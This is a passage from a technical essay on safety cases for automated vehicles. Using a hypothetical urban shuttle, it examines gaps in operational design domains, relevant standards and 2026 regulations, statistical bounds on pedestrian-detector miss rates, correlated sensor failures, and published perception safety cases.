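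This wording requires more than Hawkins and colleagues think is possible. They write that an urban street has too many operating scenarios for anyone to specify exhaustively, and elsewhere in the same stage they ask only for scenarios that are "sufficiently complete and correct". If the shuttle company copied the pattern word for word, a reviewer could dispute its top claim by quoting the guidance. The company would do better to claim that its list of scenarios is sufficient for a stated purpose and then show why.

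People reviewing an ODD can use the domain model to check that "doors" is on the list, but not that the entry is detailed enough. They would recognize that a door's material matters only if they knew how the lidar works, so they need to understand the sensors as well as the operating environment.

York's overall argument includes the claim that the system remains safe outside its operating context. This claim was needed for the shuttle in the cloudburst. A later stage of the process covers how the system recognises the boundary of that context. For scenarios inside the context that nobody identified, Hawkins and colleagues rely on resilience, the ability to adapt safely to events that the designers did not plan for.

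### Standards for describing the environment

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, offers a vocabulary for writing an ODD. It sorts attributes into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (including other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). If the shuttle company entered C1 under these headings, it would leave the entry for other traffic blank, and somebody would probably notice. The vocabulary is less helpful for deciding which values matter. A team could fill in "rain" and "daylight" and still overlook reflections from a wet road after the rain has stopped.

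An ODD also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't mention, such as the height of the sun in the shuttle's case. If unlisted conditions are allowed, the shuttle may drive into a low sun, and the company must show that it can do so safely. If they are forbidden, the company doesn't need that evidence, but the ODD must list every ordinary thing the shuttle may encounter on the street, including pigeons and parked bicycles. The stricter rule is safer in principle, but operators will ignore it for anything they consider harmless, which might include low sun.

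UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, first appeared in 2020. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) cite it as an example of a trend toward standards that set high-level objectives without prescribing exactly how developers meet them. UL 4600 provides long lists of topics, including features of the environment, that a developer must address or justify leaving out. An assessor can use these lists to spot a listed condition that the safety case omits, but not a condition that the lists omit too.

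The current edition of ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Glare from a wet road, for example, is an unknown hazardous scenario until someone thinks of it. A test drive or a reviewer's question can make it known. If the engineers then improve the camera, it becomes known and safe. The developers must show that the remaining hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, pose an acceptably small risk. They can count the known ones, but for the unknown ones they have to argue from how long they searched and how rarely they still find something new.

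The MISRA white paper divides the claim that road transport is safe into separate claims about the vehicle, the people inside it, and the road network with its supporting services. Satisfying all three does not guarantee the overall claim, because one party may have made a false assumption about another's work. The white paper also notes that a vehicle's intended environment can include exceptional places, such as a camping pitch in a field. The shuttle probably has exceptional places too, such as the yard where it charges overnight, and the definition "urban streets" may not cover them.

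### UN and EU rules in 2026

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles. They include UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Reports differ on when the rules take effect. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirates news agency WAM, gives a date about one month after adoption. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the UN working party expected January 2027. The later date is more reliable because it comes from a named official.

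The first versions of the rules do not include a taxonomy for describing ODDs, which the drafters left for later, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, a summary of their plans. Two manufacturers can therefore describe the same street in different terms, and the approval authority has to work out whether they mean the same thing by "light rain". A companion document, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), will include guidance on ODDs. It is meant to help people interpret the rules and creates no new obligations. The working group foresees at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with final drafts no later than January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

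The European Union has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. According to their introduction on EUR-Lex, they include criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios. Until this year, the rules allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes unlimited registrations possible for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space.

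A car park is a much smaller environment than a city, so the European rules for automated driving there are more specific. The car may not exceed 30 km/h. Before it sets off, the system must check every activation condition against the declared ODD. The tests include stopping for an object behind a curve, in a parking space, and at the top and bottom of a ramp. The manufacturer selects scenarios that suit its ODD, and the authority can demand further scenarios within it. If the manufacturer left something out of the ODD, such as a puddle that reflects the ceiling lights, the tests could easily omit it too.

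One definition in these rules shows how hard it is to describe the environment separately from the vehicle's abilities. In two of the four collision-avoidance tests, staff place the "smallest relevant object" around the stationary car or in its path. The European Commission defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies its size. A car can therefore pass both tests by reacting to the smallest person it is known to detect. Neither test would reveal that a smaller person, perhaps a toddler crouching behind a pillar, also uses the car park. The manufacturer's duty is wider than these tests, because another clause requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path.

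### Six gaps in a written ODD

The simplest gap is a missing attribute. C1 does not mention hills. On a level road, the shuttle needs about 21 metres to stop from 40 km/h. On a street that descends by 10 per cent, the same braking force slows it at only about 3 metres per second squared, and it needs about 26 metres. A shuttle that first detects a pedestrian 21 metres ahead on that street would still be moving at about 20 km/h when it reached that person, even though the detector met the standard in A1 and the brakes worked normally.

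An ODD can also list every relevant attribute but omit how they combine. Ten attributes with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations, the kind of large number of cases that Hawkins and colleagues warn about. Engineers often settle for testing every pair of values at least once. That leaves only 405 pairs, and a well-chosen drive covers 45 of them. However, some failures occur only when three conditions combine. Suppose the shuttle can handle any two of darkness, rain and black coats, but not all three together. A test plan that covers every pair may never include a black coat on a rainy night.

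A boundary can be vague even when it includes a number. Weather services commonly put the upper limit of light rain at about 2.5 millimetres an hour. If it rains at 12 millimetres an hour for ten minutes and then stops, the total for that hour is 2 millimetres, so an operator who checks the hourly figure would classify the rain as light. During those ten minutes, though, the camera would be operating in rain almost five times as heavy as the limit. To make the limit precise, the company would have to state the period over which it averages the rain, and choose one short enough to capture bursts that affect the camera.

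Some operating conditions are clear on paper, but the vehicle can't measure them. *Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems* (Warg and Skoglund, 2019) describes a hypothetical motorway autopilot that a driver may switch on only on roads certified for automated driving. The paper assumes that the autopilot's behaviour is undefined on any other road, so switching it on there by mistake would be very dangerous. The car has to work out from satellite signals and a map whether it is on a certified road, and an attacker could send it false signals. The paper therefore adds a security goal of protecting the integrity of the position data. The shuttle would have a similar difficulty if C1 excluded ice, because it may have no way to recognise ice before a wheel slips.

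Other road users are part of the physical environment in MISRA's model, but their behaviour is easy to leave out of an ODD because it is not a property of the place. At half past three, the shuttle passes a school. A child runs out from behind a parked van at 3 metres per second and enters the shuttle's path after 2 metres, or about two-thirds of a second. The shuttle covers about 7 metres in that time, a third of its stopping distance. Even a perfect detector would not help if the child appeared within the shuttle's stopping distance. Under J1, detecting people "in time" is enough, but J1 does not include how often they appear too late. The company needs to describe how people behave near schools and parked vehicles, and probably to lower the shuttle's speed there.

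Finally, the environment can change after the authority has approved the vehicle. Suppose the city switches off every second street lamp after midnight to save electricity. The company made its night recordings under full lighting, so they no longer represent the route. Nobody at the city knows that the shuttle's safety case depends on the lamps. The European parking rules require a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD, which works when the people planning the change know about the process. MISRA thinks organisations are unlikely to disclose their assumptions about one another, because the car industry is competitive and guards its intellectual property.

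### What an omitted condition does to the numbers

The shuttle example can show how much a small omission matters. Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in 99 per cent of encounters. The remaining 1 per cent take place in low sun on wet roads, where it misses 1 in 100. The overall miss rate is

0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 = 1.99/10,000.

This is about double the rate the company assumed in A1. Half of all misses come from 1 per cent of the encounters.

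Doubling the rate is bad, but the assessor who has to approve the shuttle is in a weaker position still, because she doesn't know the miss rate in the omitted condition. About 30,000 encounters without a miss support a rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, but only for the conditions that the recorded drives sampled. If none of the drives included low sun on wet roads, the recordings are compatible with a detector that misses every single pedestrian there. The highest overall rate that she can't rule out is then

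0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1 = 101/10,000,

or about 1 in 100. The guarantee is a hundred times weaker than A1, even though the actual rate may be only twice as high, or no higher at all.

If the company recorded another 300,000 flawless encounters on dry roads, the bound would stay at about 1 in 100, because nearly all of it comes from low sun on wet roads, the condition without samples. The bound also depends on that condition making up 1 per cent of encounters. If it made up 5 per cent, the bound would be about 1 in 20, and if nobody knows how common it is, the assessor can't calculate a useful bound.

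A modest number of drives in low sun on wet roads would help much more. About 300 encounters in those conditions without a miss would support an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the miss rate, again at 95 per cent confidence. The overall bound would then fall to 1.99 in 10,000. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the assessor could be at least 90 per cent confident in the combined result.

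That remedy requires somebody to have thought of the condition, but a fair random sample would include it anyway. If the company drew 30,000 encounters at random from the whole service, about 300 of them would take place in low sun on wet roads. At the miss rates assumed above, the engineers could expect about six misses in the whole sample, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 1 in 400. To draw such a sample, however, the company would need to run the shuttle with a safety driver in all the weather that the ODD allows and in every season, not just for three months in summer, and its staff would have to notice the pedestrians that the detector missed.

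### Whether an ODD can ever be complete

People can drive without a list of conditions. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of someone who sets out to drive from York to London with a partly defined goal and fills in the details on the way. An automated vehicle has to make those decisions without a human understanding of context. Its engineers can try to settle the details in advance, but the vehicle will keep encountering ones they did not consider.

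Burton, McDermid and Garnett (2021), in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving*, attribute part of the difficulty to emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between parts of a system and may not be visible in any part alone. For example, once local people learn that the shuttle always stops for them, they may step out in front of it without looking. The company could not have recorded this before the service started, because the shuttle's presence caused it. A list that was complete at approval could therefore be out of date within a few months.

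Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of UL 4600, has argued that the distribution of rare events also matters. If a few causes account for most surprises, engineers will find and fix them quickly. If surprises come from a very large number of rare causes (a heavy tail), fixing each one as it appears makes little difference.

Suppose a shuttle meets a surprise once in every 1,000 encounters, in a small town and in a large city alike. The town has 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10,000 encounters, and the city has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 million. After a million encounters in the town, engineers have seen every kind about 100 times and can fix them all. After a million encounters in the city, they have seen only about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. Even if they fix all of those perfectly, the shuttle still meets a surprise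 about once in every 1,100 encounters.

Nobody has shown that every city street has a tail as heavy as this one. But a company can't assume that its streets resemble the small town just because its engineers have stopped finding common problems. Regulators haven't settled the question either. The UN is discussing end-to-end driving systems, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions. As part of those discussions, Japan has collected the views of governments and industry on topics that include how to handle unknown scenarios, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

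Engineers can answer the claim that the environment is too open to list in several ways, most practically by making it smaller. The European parking rules do this by limiting the place and the speed, and the shuttle company could keep to one route in daylight. Fewer conditions then need evidence, and a low speed shortens the stopping distance in every condition, including those nobody thought of. A smaller ODD can still contain children, animals and puddles, so restricting it does not prove that the shorter list is complete. The restrictions also add boundaries, and the shuttle must recognise when it crosses one.

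A company can instead argue from the quality of its search, as Rushby proposed. It might show that it worked through ISO 34503 heading by heading, had the result reviewed as York recommends, and compared the scenarios with a year of recordings from another operator. But people with the same vocabulary and training tend to overlook the same things, such as the low sun, so five such reviewers provide less assurance than five independent ones would.

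Observers can also estimate the chance that their next observation will be of a new kind. They divide the number of kinds they have met exactly once by the total number of observations, a method that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. In the large city above, about 905 kinds of surprise would have occurred exactly once in the million encounters. The estimated chance of a new kind is therefore 905 in a million, or about 1 in 1,100, which agrees with the true figure.

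This estimate is more useful than a statement that the search was thorough, because later data can show that it is wrong. But it relies on the same random sampling as before. If the million encounters all took place between April and September, the result does not apply to snow. The engineers also have to recognise surprises and agree on what counts as a new kind. The estimate covers only how often new kinds appear, not how dangerous they are, so a plastic bag in the road and a person lying in the road could each count as one new kind.

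The last reply is to accept that some conditions will remain unknown and to state the residual risk. Burton and colleagues aim for an acceptable level of residual risk. EU law makes a similar allowance. A legal text on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, describes an automated driving system as one that can manage all the situations "reasonably expected" within its ODD, which are fewer than all those that could occur there. If the residual risk is stated honestly, pedestrians and regulators at least know what they are accepting. But somebody has to show that the risk is small, and the recordings can't show that for a condition they didn't sample. The shuttle company could declare a residual risk of 2 misses in 10,000 acceptable even though its evidence could not rule out any miss rate below 1 in 100.

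These replies work best together. A restricted ODD reduces the number of conditions, a good search finds many of those that remain, and random sampling gives some idea of what the search missed. If the shuttle company could do only one of them at the start, restricting the ODD would be best, because it lowers the risk from conditions nobody has identified yet.

### What readers can learn from published documents

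Outsiders can check very little of this because complete safety cases for automated vehicles are rarely public. Most of the available material consists of fragments and patterns, which are arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system. Hawkins and colleagues supply patterns and short examples, and expect future case studies to provide fuller ones. Warg and Skoglund built an argument for their positioning device and demonstrated the motorway autopilot with model cars, but printed only parts of the argument for lack of space. MISRA offers claim structures for road transport as a whole and notes that nobody currently produces a single argument on that scale.

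A reader can still establish some things with certainty from a published ODD. If C1 were public, anyone could see that it omits hills and other road users, and that it leaves "light rain" undefined. They could also see whether the company argued that the list was complete or simply attached it to the top claim. They could not learn from it how steep the streets are or how the camera performs in glare. The company might have left out hills because its route is flat, in which case the omission is harmless until someone extends the route to hilly streets.

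Conversely, a long and careful ODD can give a reader too much confidence in a vehicle. Suppose a second company publishes twenty precise pages on rain, light, gradients and school hours. The document shows that its engineers considered those conditions, but not that the vehicle detects people in them. A reader comparing the two companies' documents could not tell which shuttle was safer for pedestrians.

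## Published safety cases: assumptions about perception

A company with a carefully written ODD still has to show that its vehicle detects people in the listed conditions. Most of the evidence comes from testing one component, such as a detector, on recorded images. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out the gap between such tests and claims about the safety of the whole vehicle. It takes two sample claims from the templates of Bloomfield and colleagues: that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images containing them. The templates do not explain how a change in the detection rate would affect the crash rate.

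### From a crash limit to a missed frame

Salay and colleagues, who work at the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker Denso, wrote a GSN template to connect the two. Its top claim limits the probability that mistakes by one perception component cause a crash, assuming that every other part of the vehicle works as designed. Engineers support that claim in four steps:

1. From the vehicle's hazard analysis, they list the situations in which perception mistakes could cause a crash, and give each one a share of the permitted probability. They keep back another share for situations missing from the list.
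2. For each situation, they multiply three figures: how often it arises, how likely the component is to make a dangerous sequence of mistakes in it, and how likely that sequence is to end in a crash. They must also show that no other sequence of mistakes could cause a crash there.
3. They work out the second figure separately for each condition that affects perception, such as rain or lighting, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs.
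4. They convert the sequence of mistakes into an error rate for single frames (one camera image or one lidar scan each), because tests measure a detector frame by frame.

Any condition not listed in step 3 falls into a "nominal" category with ordinary driving. For the shuttle, low sun on a wet road would count as nominal. Salay and colleagues recognise the problem and want a later version to separate ordinary cases from the remaining difficult ones.

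Step 1 also depends on a list, for which they suggest an American catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes. As they note, this assumes that data about human drivers' crashes apply to automated vehicles. An automated vehicle that mistakes a reflection for a clear road may crash in situations where people rarely do.

The case study concerns a lidar detector in a car that approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h. At the worst moment, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second, makes a crash unavoidable. The car's tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. For a crash to become unavoidable, the detector must therefore miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames, out of at most 55 during the approach. The test frames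 show clear summer days and came from KITTI, a public collection of recordings made in and around Karlsruhe.

| Scene | Frames tested | Missed | Upper limit at 99% confidence | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 in 100,000 |
| Crowded (more than 10 objects within 40 m) | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 206 in 100,000 |

After weighting the two scenes, Salay and colleagues obtain a limit of about 1 dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. They cautiously treat every such sequence as a crash, and they assume that junctions are 500 metres apart with one approach at each. The limit would therefore allow one such crash every 5,000 kilometres. That would be a very poor record for a real car, though the true rate could be far lower.

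Crowded scenes contribute almost 90 per cent of this limit, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them. The limit for crowded scenes is high because the engineers had only 67 crowded frames, with about three misses. It should probably be higher still, because Salay and colleagues used an approximation that works poorly with so few misses. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 15 per cent per frame, which raises the chance of 14 or more misses in a crowded scene from 0.2 per cent to almost 4 per cent. The template is therefore most useful for showing where to collect more data.

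The last column also assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If 1 stopped car in 1,000 were unrecognisable to the detector, perhaps because of an odd load on the back, the miss rate per frame would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in 1,479 frames. But the chance of missing a stopped car throughout the approach would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit Salay and colleagues calculated for all approaches together.

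### SMIRK and the guidance behind it

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives argument patterns for a single learned component, covering its safety requirements, data, training and installation in the vehicle. The University of York published it before York's procedure for operating contexts. Assumption A1.1, near the top of the argument, is that the system's engineers gave the component the right safety requirements. The evidence for this assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system, so the component's own safety case can be sound even if its requirements are wrong.

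In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians, and published the software, the images and the complete safety case for its learned component. Few other safety cases can be examined this closely. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds, a detector uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. If so, a second learned model, part of what the team calls a "safety cage", checks whether the image resembles the training data. Simple rules also reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

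The SMIRK team deliberately chose a simple ODD: a rural road with one lane, clear markings and no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, speeds up to 70 km/h, and clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. This excludes the low sun that causes problems for the shuttle. The safety case is long even for this simple environment.

One of SMIRK's requirements is that the component identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy. Borg and colleagues took that figure from an illustrative example in AMLAS and then tested whether SMIRK could achieve it. Those tests can show that the target is attainable, but not how many collisions remain when SMIRK meets it. Salay and colleagues' template starts from the permitted crash probability, so engineers who use it have to address the remaining collision risk first.

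SMIRK's requirements handle successive frames more carefully. In 99 per cent of five-frame sequences, the component may miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame. Testers can count such sequences directly, without assuming that errors are independent. But the requirements set no limit for the remaining 1 per cent, so SMIRK could miss the pedestrian in all five frames of those sequences and still comply. A1, the shuttle's assumption about missed pedestrians, allows only 1 miss in 10,000 encounters.

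### Seven assumptions

Perception arguments rely on at least seven assumptions, which enter at different points.

| Assumption | Where it sits | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The test data represent the road. | Between test results and the claim about the component | Unless the tests included no rainy nights |
| The labels are correct. | Inside the test evidence | Unless the staff overlooked people in shadow |
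| Errors in successive frames are independent. | Between single frames and whole encounters | Unless the detector misses an unusual object in every frame |
| The object classes cover what appears. | In the component's requirements | Unless someone is lying in the road |
| A stated confidence tracks accuracy. | Where the detector passes its results to later software | Unless the detector is confident about unfamiliar objects |
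| Later stages tolerate the remaining errors. | In the vehicle-level argument that sets the component's target | Unless the tracker forgets people too soon |
| Redundant sensors fail independently. | In the step that combines the sensors | Unless one condition impairs both |

SMIRK's data represent its ODD almost by definition, because Borg and colleagues decided which pedestrians belonged in the ODD by looking through the simulator's catalogue of figures instead of using traffic observations and accident statistics. They took eight figures from the catalogue, in which every child is a boy and every road worker is a man. The team then generated 4,928 scenarios by varying the pedestrian's path, speed and distance, but the car stood still in all of them. Even if these images cover the simulated road, they may not resemble the view from a moving car on a real one.

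The team reserved three of the eight figures, including the child, for the final verification. This is a better test than reusing familiar figures, although three is a small sample of people. The objects that SMIRK must not brake for are even less varied: a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of simulated negative examples among their main lessons.

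In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues accept that data can rarely cover every combination of conditions, and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they do not matter. They also want the verification data to concentrate on difficult conditions, which a normal sample of driving seldom contains. To estimate the error rate on the road from such data, developers first have to weight each condition by how often it occurs, as in step 3 of Salay and colleagues' template.

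Labels can strongly affect the results. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images in which three specialists first labelled by majority vote and then settled their disagreements by adjudication. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors with the second set of labels. SMIRK avoids this problem because its simulator specifies which pixels belong to the pedestrian, but the shuttle company still faces it because its staff label recorded drives by hand.

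SMIRK's developers state that it is not designed for people who are sitting or lying on the road, which leaves a gap in its object classes. The safety cage could add to the missed detections, because it may reject a correct detection of an unusual-looking person as too unlike the training data. Borg and colleagues guarded against false alarms because they judged that a driver can brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can't counteract a needless emergency stop. The shuttle has no driver, so its company could not reuse that judgement.

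Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each object they report, and the software that uses these reports may act only on those with high scores. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, warn that these scores are often not statistically robust and that learned models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in training. The company could check whether about 90 per cent of the detections with a score of 0.9 are correct, and repeat the check for each condition in the ODD. The check would still not cover people the detector fails to report, because they have no score.

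A change to software that the detector's developers never touch can break the assumption about later stages. Suppose another team shortens the tracker's memory in the stopped-car study from nine missed frames to three, perhaps so that the car no longer brakes for objects that have gone. Eight misses, rather than 14, are then enough to be dangerous. By the same calculation, the chance of a dangerous sequence in an ordinary scene rises from about 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 34, although the detector is no worse than before.

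Hawkins and colleagues let engineers set a lower target for a learned component if other parts of the system provide redundancy. If that redundancy is weaker than the engineers think, the vehicle can be unsafe even when the component meets its target.

### Two sensors in the same bad weather

Each of the shuttle's two sensors misses 1 pedestrian in 100, so under A2 both miss the same person in 1 encounter in 10,000. Carmakers combine sensors that work at different wavelengths so that one can make up for the other's weaknesses. This helps less in conditions that impair both sensors.

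Suppose that 1 per cent of encounters take place in spray thrown up by lorries, where each sensor misses half the people. If each sensor's overall rate is still 1 in 100, it must miss only about 0.505 per cent of people everywhere else. Suppose also that, within each condition, an error by one sensor does not make an error by the other more likely. The chance that both miss the same person is then

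0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.00505 × 0.00505 = 0.0025,

or about 25 in 10,000. That is 25 times the rate in A1, and 99 per cent of the joint misses happen in the spray.

There is a general rule behind this result. If two sensors have the same miss rate as each other in every condition, and independent errors within each condition, then

joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate between conditions.

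Multiplying the two averages leaves out the second term. In this example, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is about 24 in 10,000.

The camera and lidar teams could each correctly report a miss rate of 1 in 100. The company's error is in how it combined the two figures, whereas in the earlier example of an omitted condition it had underestimated the detector's miss rate itself. A2 is false because the company treated spray and clear air as a single condition. C1 does not mention spray, and this gap in the ODD led to the false assumption about perception.

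If the company listed spray separately, it could replace A2 with the weaker assumption that errors are independent within each condition. It would then see that the shuttle misses about 1 pedestrian in 39,000 in clear air and 1 in 4 in spray, and would presumably keep the shuttle away from lorries on wet roads.

A fair sample of 1,000 encounters would probably be enough to find the fault. Engineers should expect two or three joint misses in it, compared with 0.1 under A2, and would have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But they can count a joint miss only if somebody knows that the pedestrian was there. Staff who label pedestrians from the camera and lidar recordings may overlook exactly those whom both sensors missed, so the company would need another source, such as an observer on the pavement.

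### Hazard analysis for perception

Molloy and McDermid adapted a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, to find such faults during design. For each flow through a chemical plant's pipes, analysts ask what would happen if there were "more" or "less" of it, or none. Molloy and McDermid applied similar guidewords to the information that perception passes to the decision-making software. The software has to treat this information as true because it has nothing to check it against.

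Most of their guidewords come from the original method, but they added "intermittent" for an object that the system identifies, then misses, then identifies again. An entry for the shuttle might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Information | Position and path of a pedestrian crossing ahead |
| Guideword | Intermittent |
| Deviation | The detector reports the pedestrian in some frames but not in others. |
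| Situation | Urban street, wet road, low sun |
| Hazard | The tracker starts again each time, so the shuttle predicts the pedestrian's path too late to stop. |
| Possible causes | Glare, or repeated changes of object class |
| New requirement | The tracker keeps the pedestrian's path when the detector loses or reclassifies them. |

This failure is realistic. The software of the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, discarded an object's past movements whenever it reclassified the object.

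The analysts here start with a wrong output and look for its causes, whereas someone writing an ODD starts with the environment and tries to remember everything in it. The analysts may therefore identify glare as a cause even though C1 does not mention the sun. The results also help justify AMLAS's assumption A1.1 because they show why the component has its requirements. Molloy and McDermid knew of no earlier method that helped engineers identify those requirements.

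They apply the guidewords to one driving scenario at a time and expect each scenario's description to reflect the ODD. An analyst who copied C1 into that description could therefore still overlook low sun. Choosing a cause also requires some knowledge of how cameras and learned models fail. The finished table contains no frequencies, so it cannot show that A1 is true.

### Driving models with no separate detector

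All of these methods need a perception component whose output someone can inspect. An end-to-end driving model may not have one. Vision-language-action models also accept instructions in ordinary language and can explain their driving in words.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial safety case for SimLingo, a VLA model that drives in a simulator using a camera. It proposes two argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. Both divide the claim by what the vehicle is doing. The SimLingo study lists nine such scenarios, including overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection, and none specifies light, weather or visibility.

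The safety case represents perception as a single function, in which SimLingo properly processes the information from its camera. It states this function as a goal and lists the camera and the simulator as context. It leaves inconsistent perception and the handling of uncertainty to future work.

The instruction patterns rely heavily on that one goal. The instruction "Reverse" is safe on an empty street but dangerous if a child is behind the car. A model that fails to register the child may accept the instruction as safe, even if it reliably rejects instructions it recognises as dangerous. A reviewer should therefore attach a defeater such as "Unless SimLingo does not register the child" to the rejection claim as well as to the goal about the camera.

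If the shuttle company replaced its detector and planner with an end-to-end model, A1 would no longer apply, because no separate component would report pedestrians. The company would have to make a claim about behaviour instead, for example that the shuttle fails to stop for at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000. It would no longer need to assume that errors in successive frames are independent or that a tracker tolerates them. It would still need to assume that the test data represent the road, and the safety argument would depend more on that assumption.

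The behavioural claim also takes a lot of data to test directly. Salay and colleagues supported their limit of 1 in 10,000 approaches with 1,546 recorded frames and a calculation that relied on independence and on the tracker. Testing the limit on whole approaches would instead require about 30,000 approaches without a failure, as for A1. Dividing the system into components greatly reduces the amount of data needed, but this reduction depends on assumptions that may be false.

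A model can also pass a behavioural test for the wrong reason. It may slow down at every marked crossing because drivers in its training data did so, whether or not it has detected a pedestrian. Tests at crossings would then provide little evidence of how it would respond to someone who steps out between parked cars.

One remedy is to put a separate monitor around the model. In their templates, Bloomfield and colleagues combine a learned component with guards that watch its environment, health and behaviour. If the company used an independent pedestrian detector as a guard, A1 would again describe something that engineers can test, but the company would also need evidence for most of the seven assumptions. It could rely on SimLingo's spoken-style commentary on the driving scene instead only if it first showed that a pedestrian who appears in the commentary also affects the steering and braking.

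## Controlled tests of perception assumptions

Several research groups have changed one driving condition at a time and counted what a detector missed. Because they used other detectors, their results can't rebut G2, the claim that the shuttle detects pedestrians in time to stop. But if the recorded drives left out a condition that made another detector fail, that failure undercuts the step from those drives to G2, and the company should run the test on its own detector. A failure matters only if the condition lies inside the ODD. C1 allows driving by day and night in dry weather or light rain, so a failure in a snowstorm does not count against G1.

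### Rain, fog, snow and darkness

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American collection of driving recordings, and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from ACDC, a Swiss collection. Their main score, average precision, falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that are not there. The last column below gives recall, the share of labelled people found, for YOLO11m. This was the most accurate of the five detectors in clear weather.

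| Condition | Inside the shuttle's ODD? | People in the test images | Loss of average precision for people, five detectors | Recall of YOLO11m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Yes | 4,242 | (baseline) | 55% |
| Night | Yes | 829 | 35–49% | 36% |
| Rain | Only if light | 1,826 | 21–27% | 42% |
| Fog | C1 does not mention fog | 238 | 9–13% | 45% |
| Snow | No | 778 | 1–11% | 47% |

Darkness lowered the detectors' scores the most, and C1 clearly allows darkness. A company that had tested only by day would face the undercutting defeater "Unless the detector misses more people at night." Fog and snow lowered the scores surprisingly little. YOLO11m's average score over four object classes rose slightly in fog, although its score for people fell by 10 per cent. A higher score for buses offset this fall, but the fog images contained only 23 buses.

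The same experiment gives mixed support to the assumption that a detector's confidence matches its accuracy. For the three YOLO detectors, confidence and accuracy differed by only 1 or 2 percentage points on average, even at night. For DETR, which has a different design, the gap was 44 points in clear weather and 58 at night.

The 55 per cent recall can't be compared directly with A1's limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, because the tests count single images, including images of distant people, while A1 concerns whole encounters within stopping distance. The tests also changed the country and the camera along with the weather, so some of the loss in recall may not be due to rain or darkness. A test on clear images from the same Swiss roads would separate the effects of rain and darkness from those of the country and camera.

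ACDC has no category for low sun, the condition that C1 leaves out, but researchers can set the sun's position in a simulator. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a 2026 simulation study, varied the sun's height and direction along with cloud, rain and fog. Dense fog and low light, combined with objects that hid one another, significantly degraded the performance of the detector YOLOv8. The shuttle company could use the same method to test glare, if simulated glare affects its camera as real glare does.

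In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that assign a class to every pixel. They checked whether the models that did well on clear images with artificial weather effects added also did well on images of real conditions from the ACDC dataset. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog. It was 0.27 between artificial brightness and real night, which was low as expected, because the brightness effect makes an image lighter. Averaged over all the effects, the correlation was 0.76.

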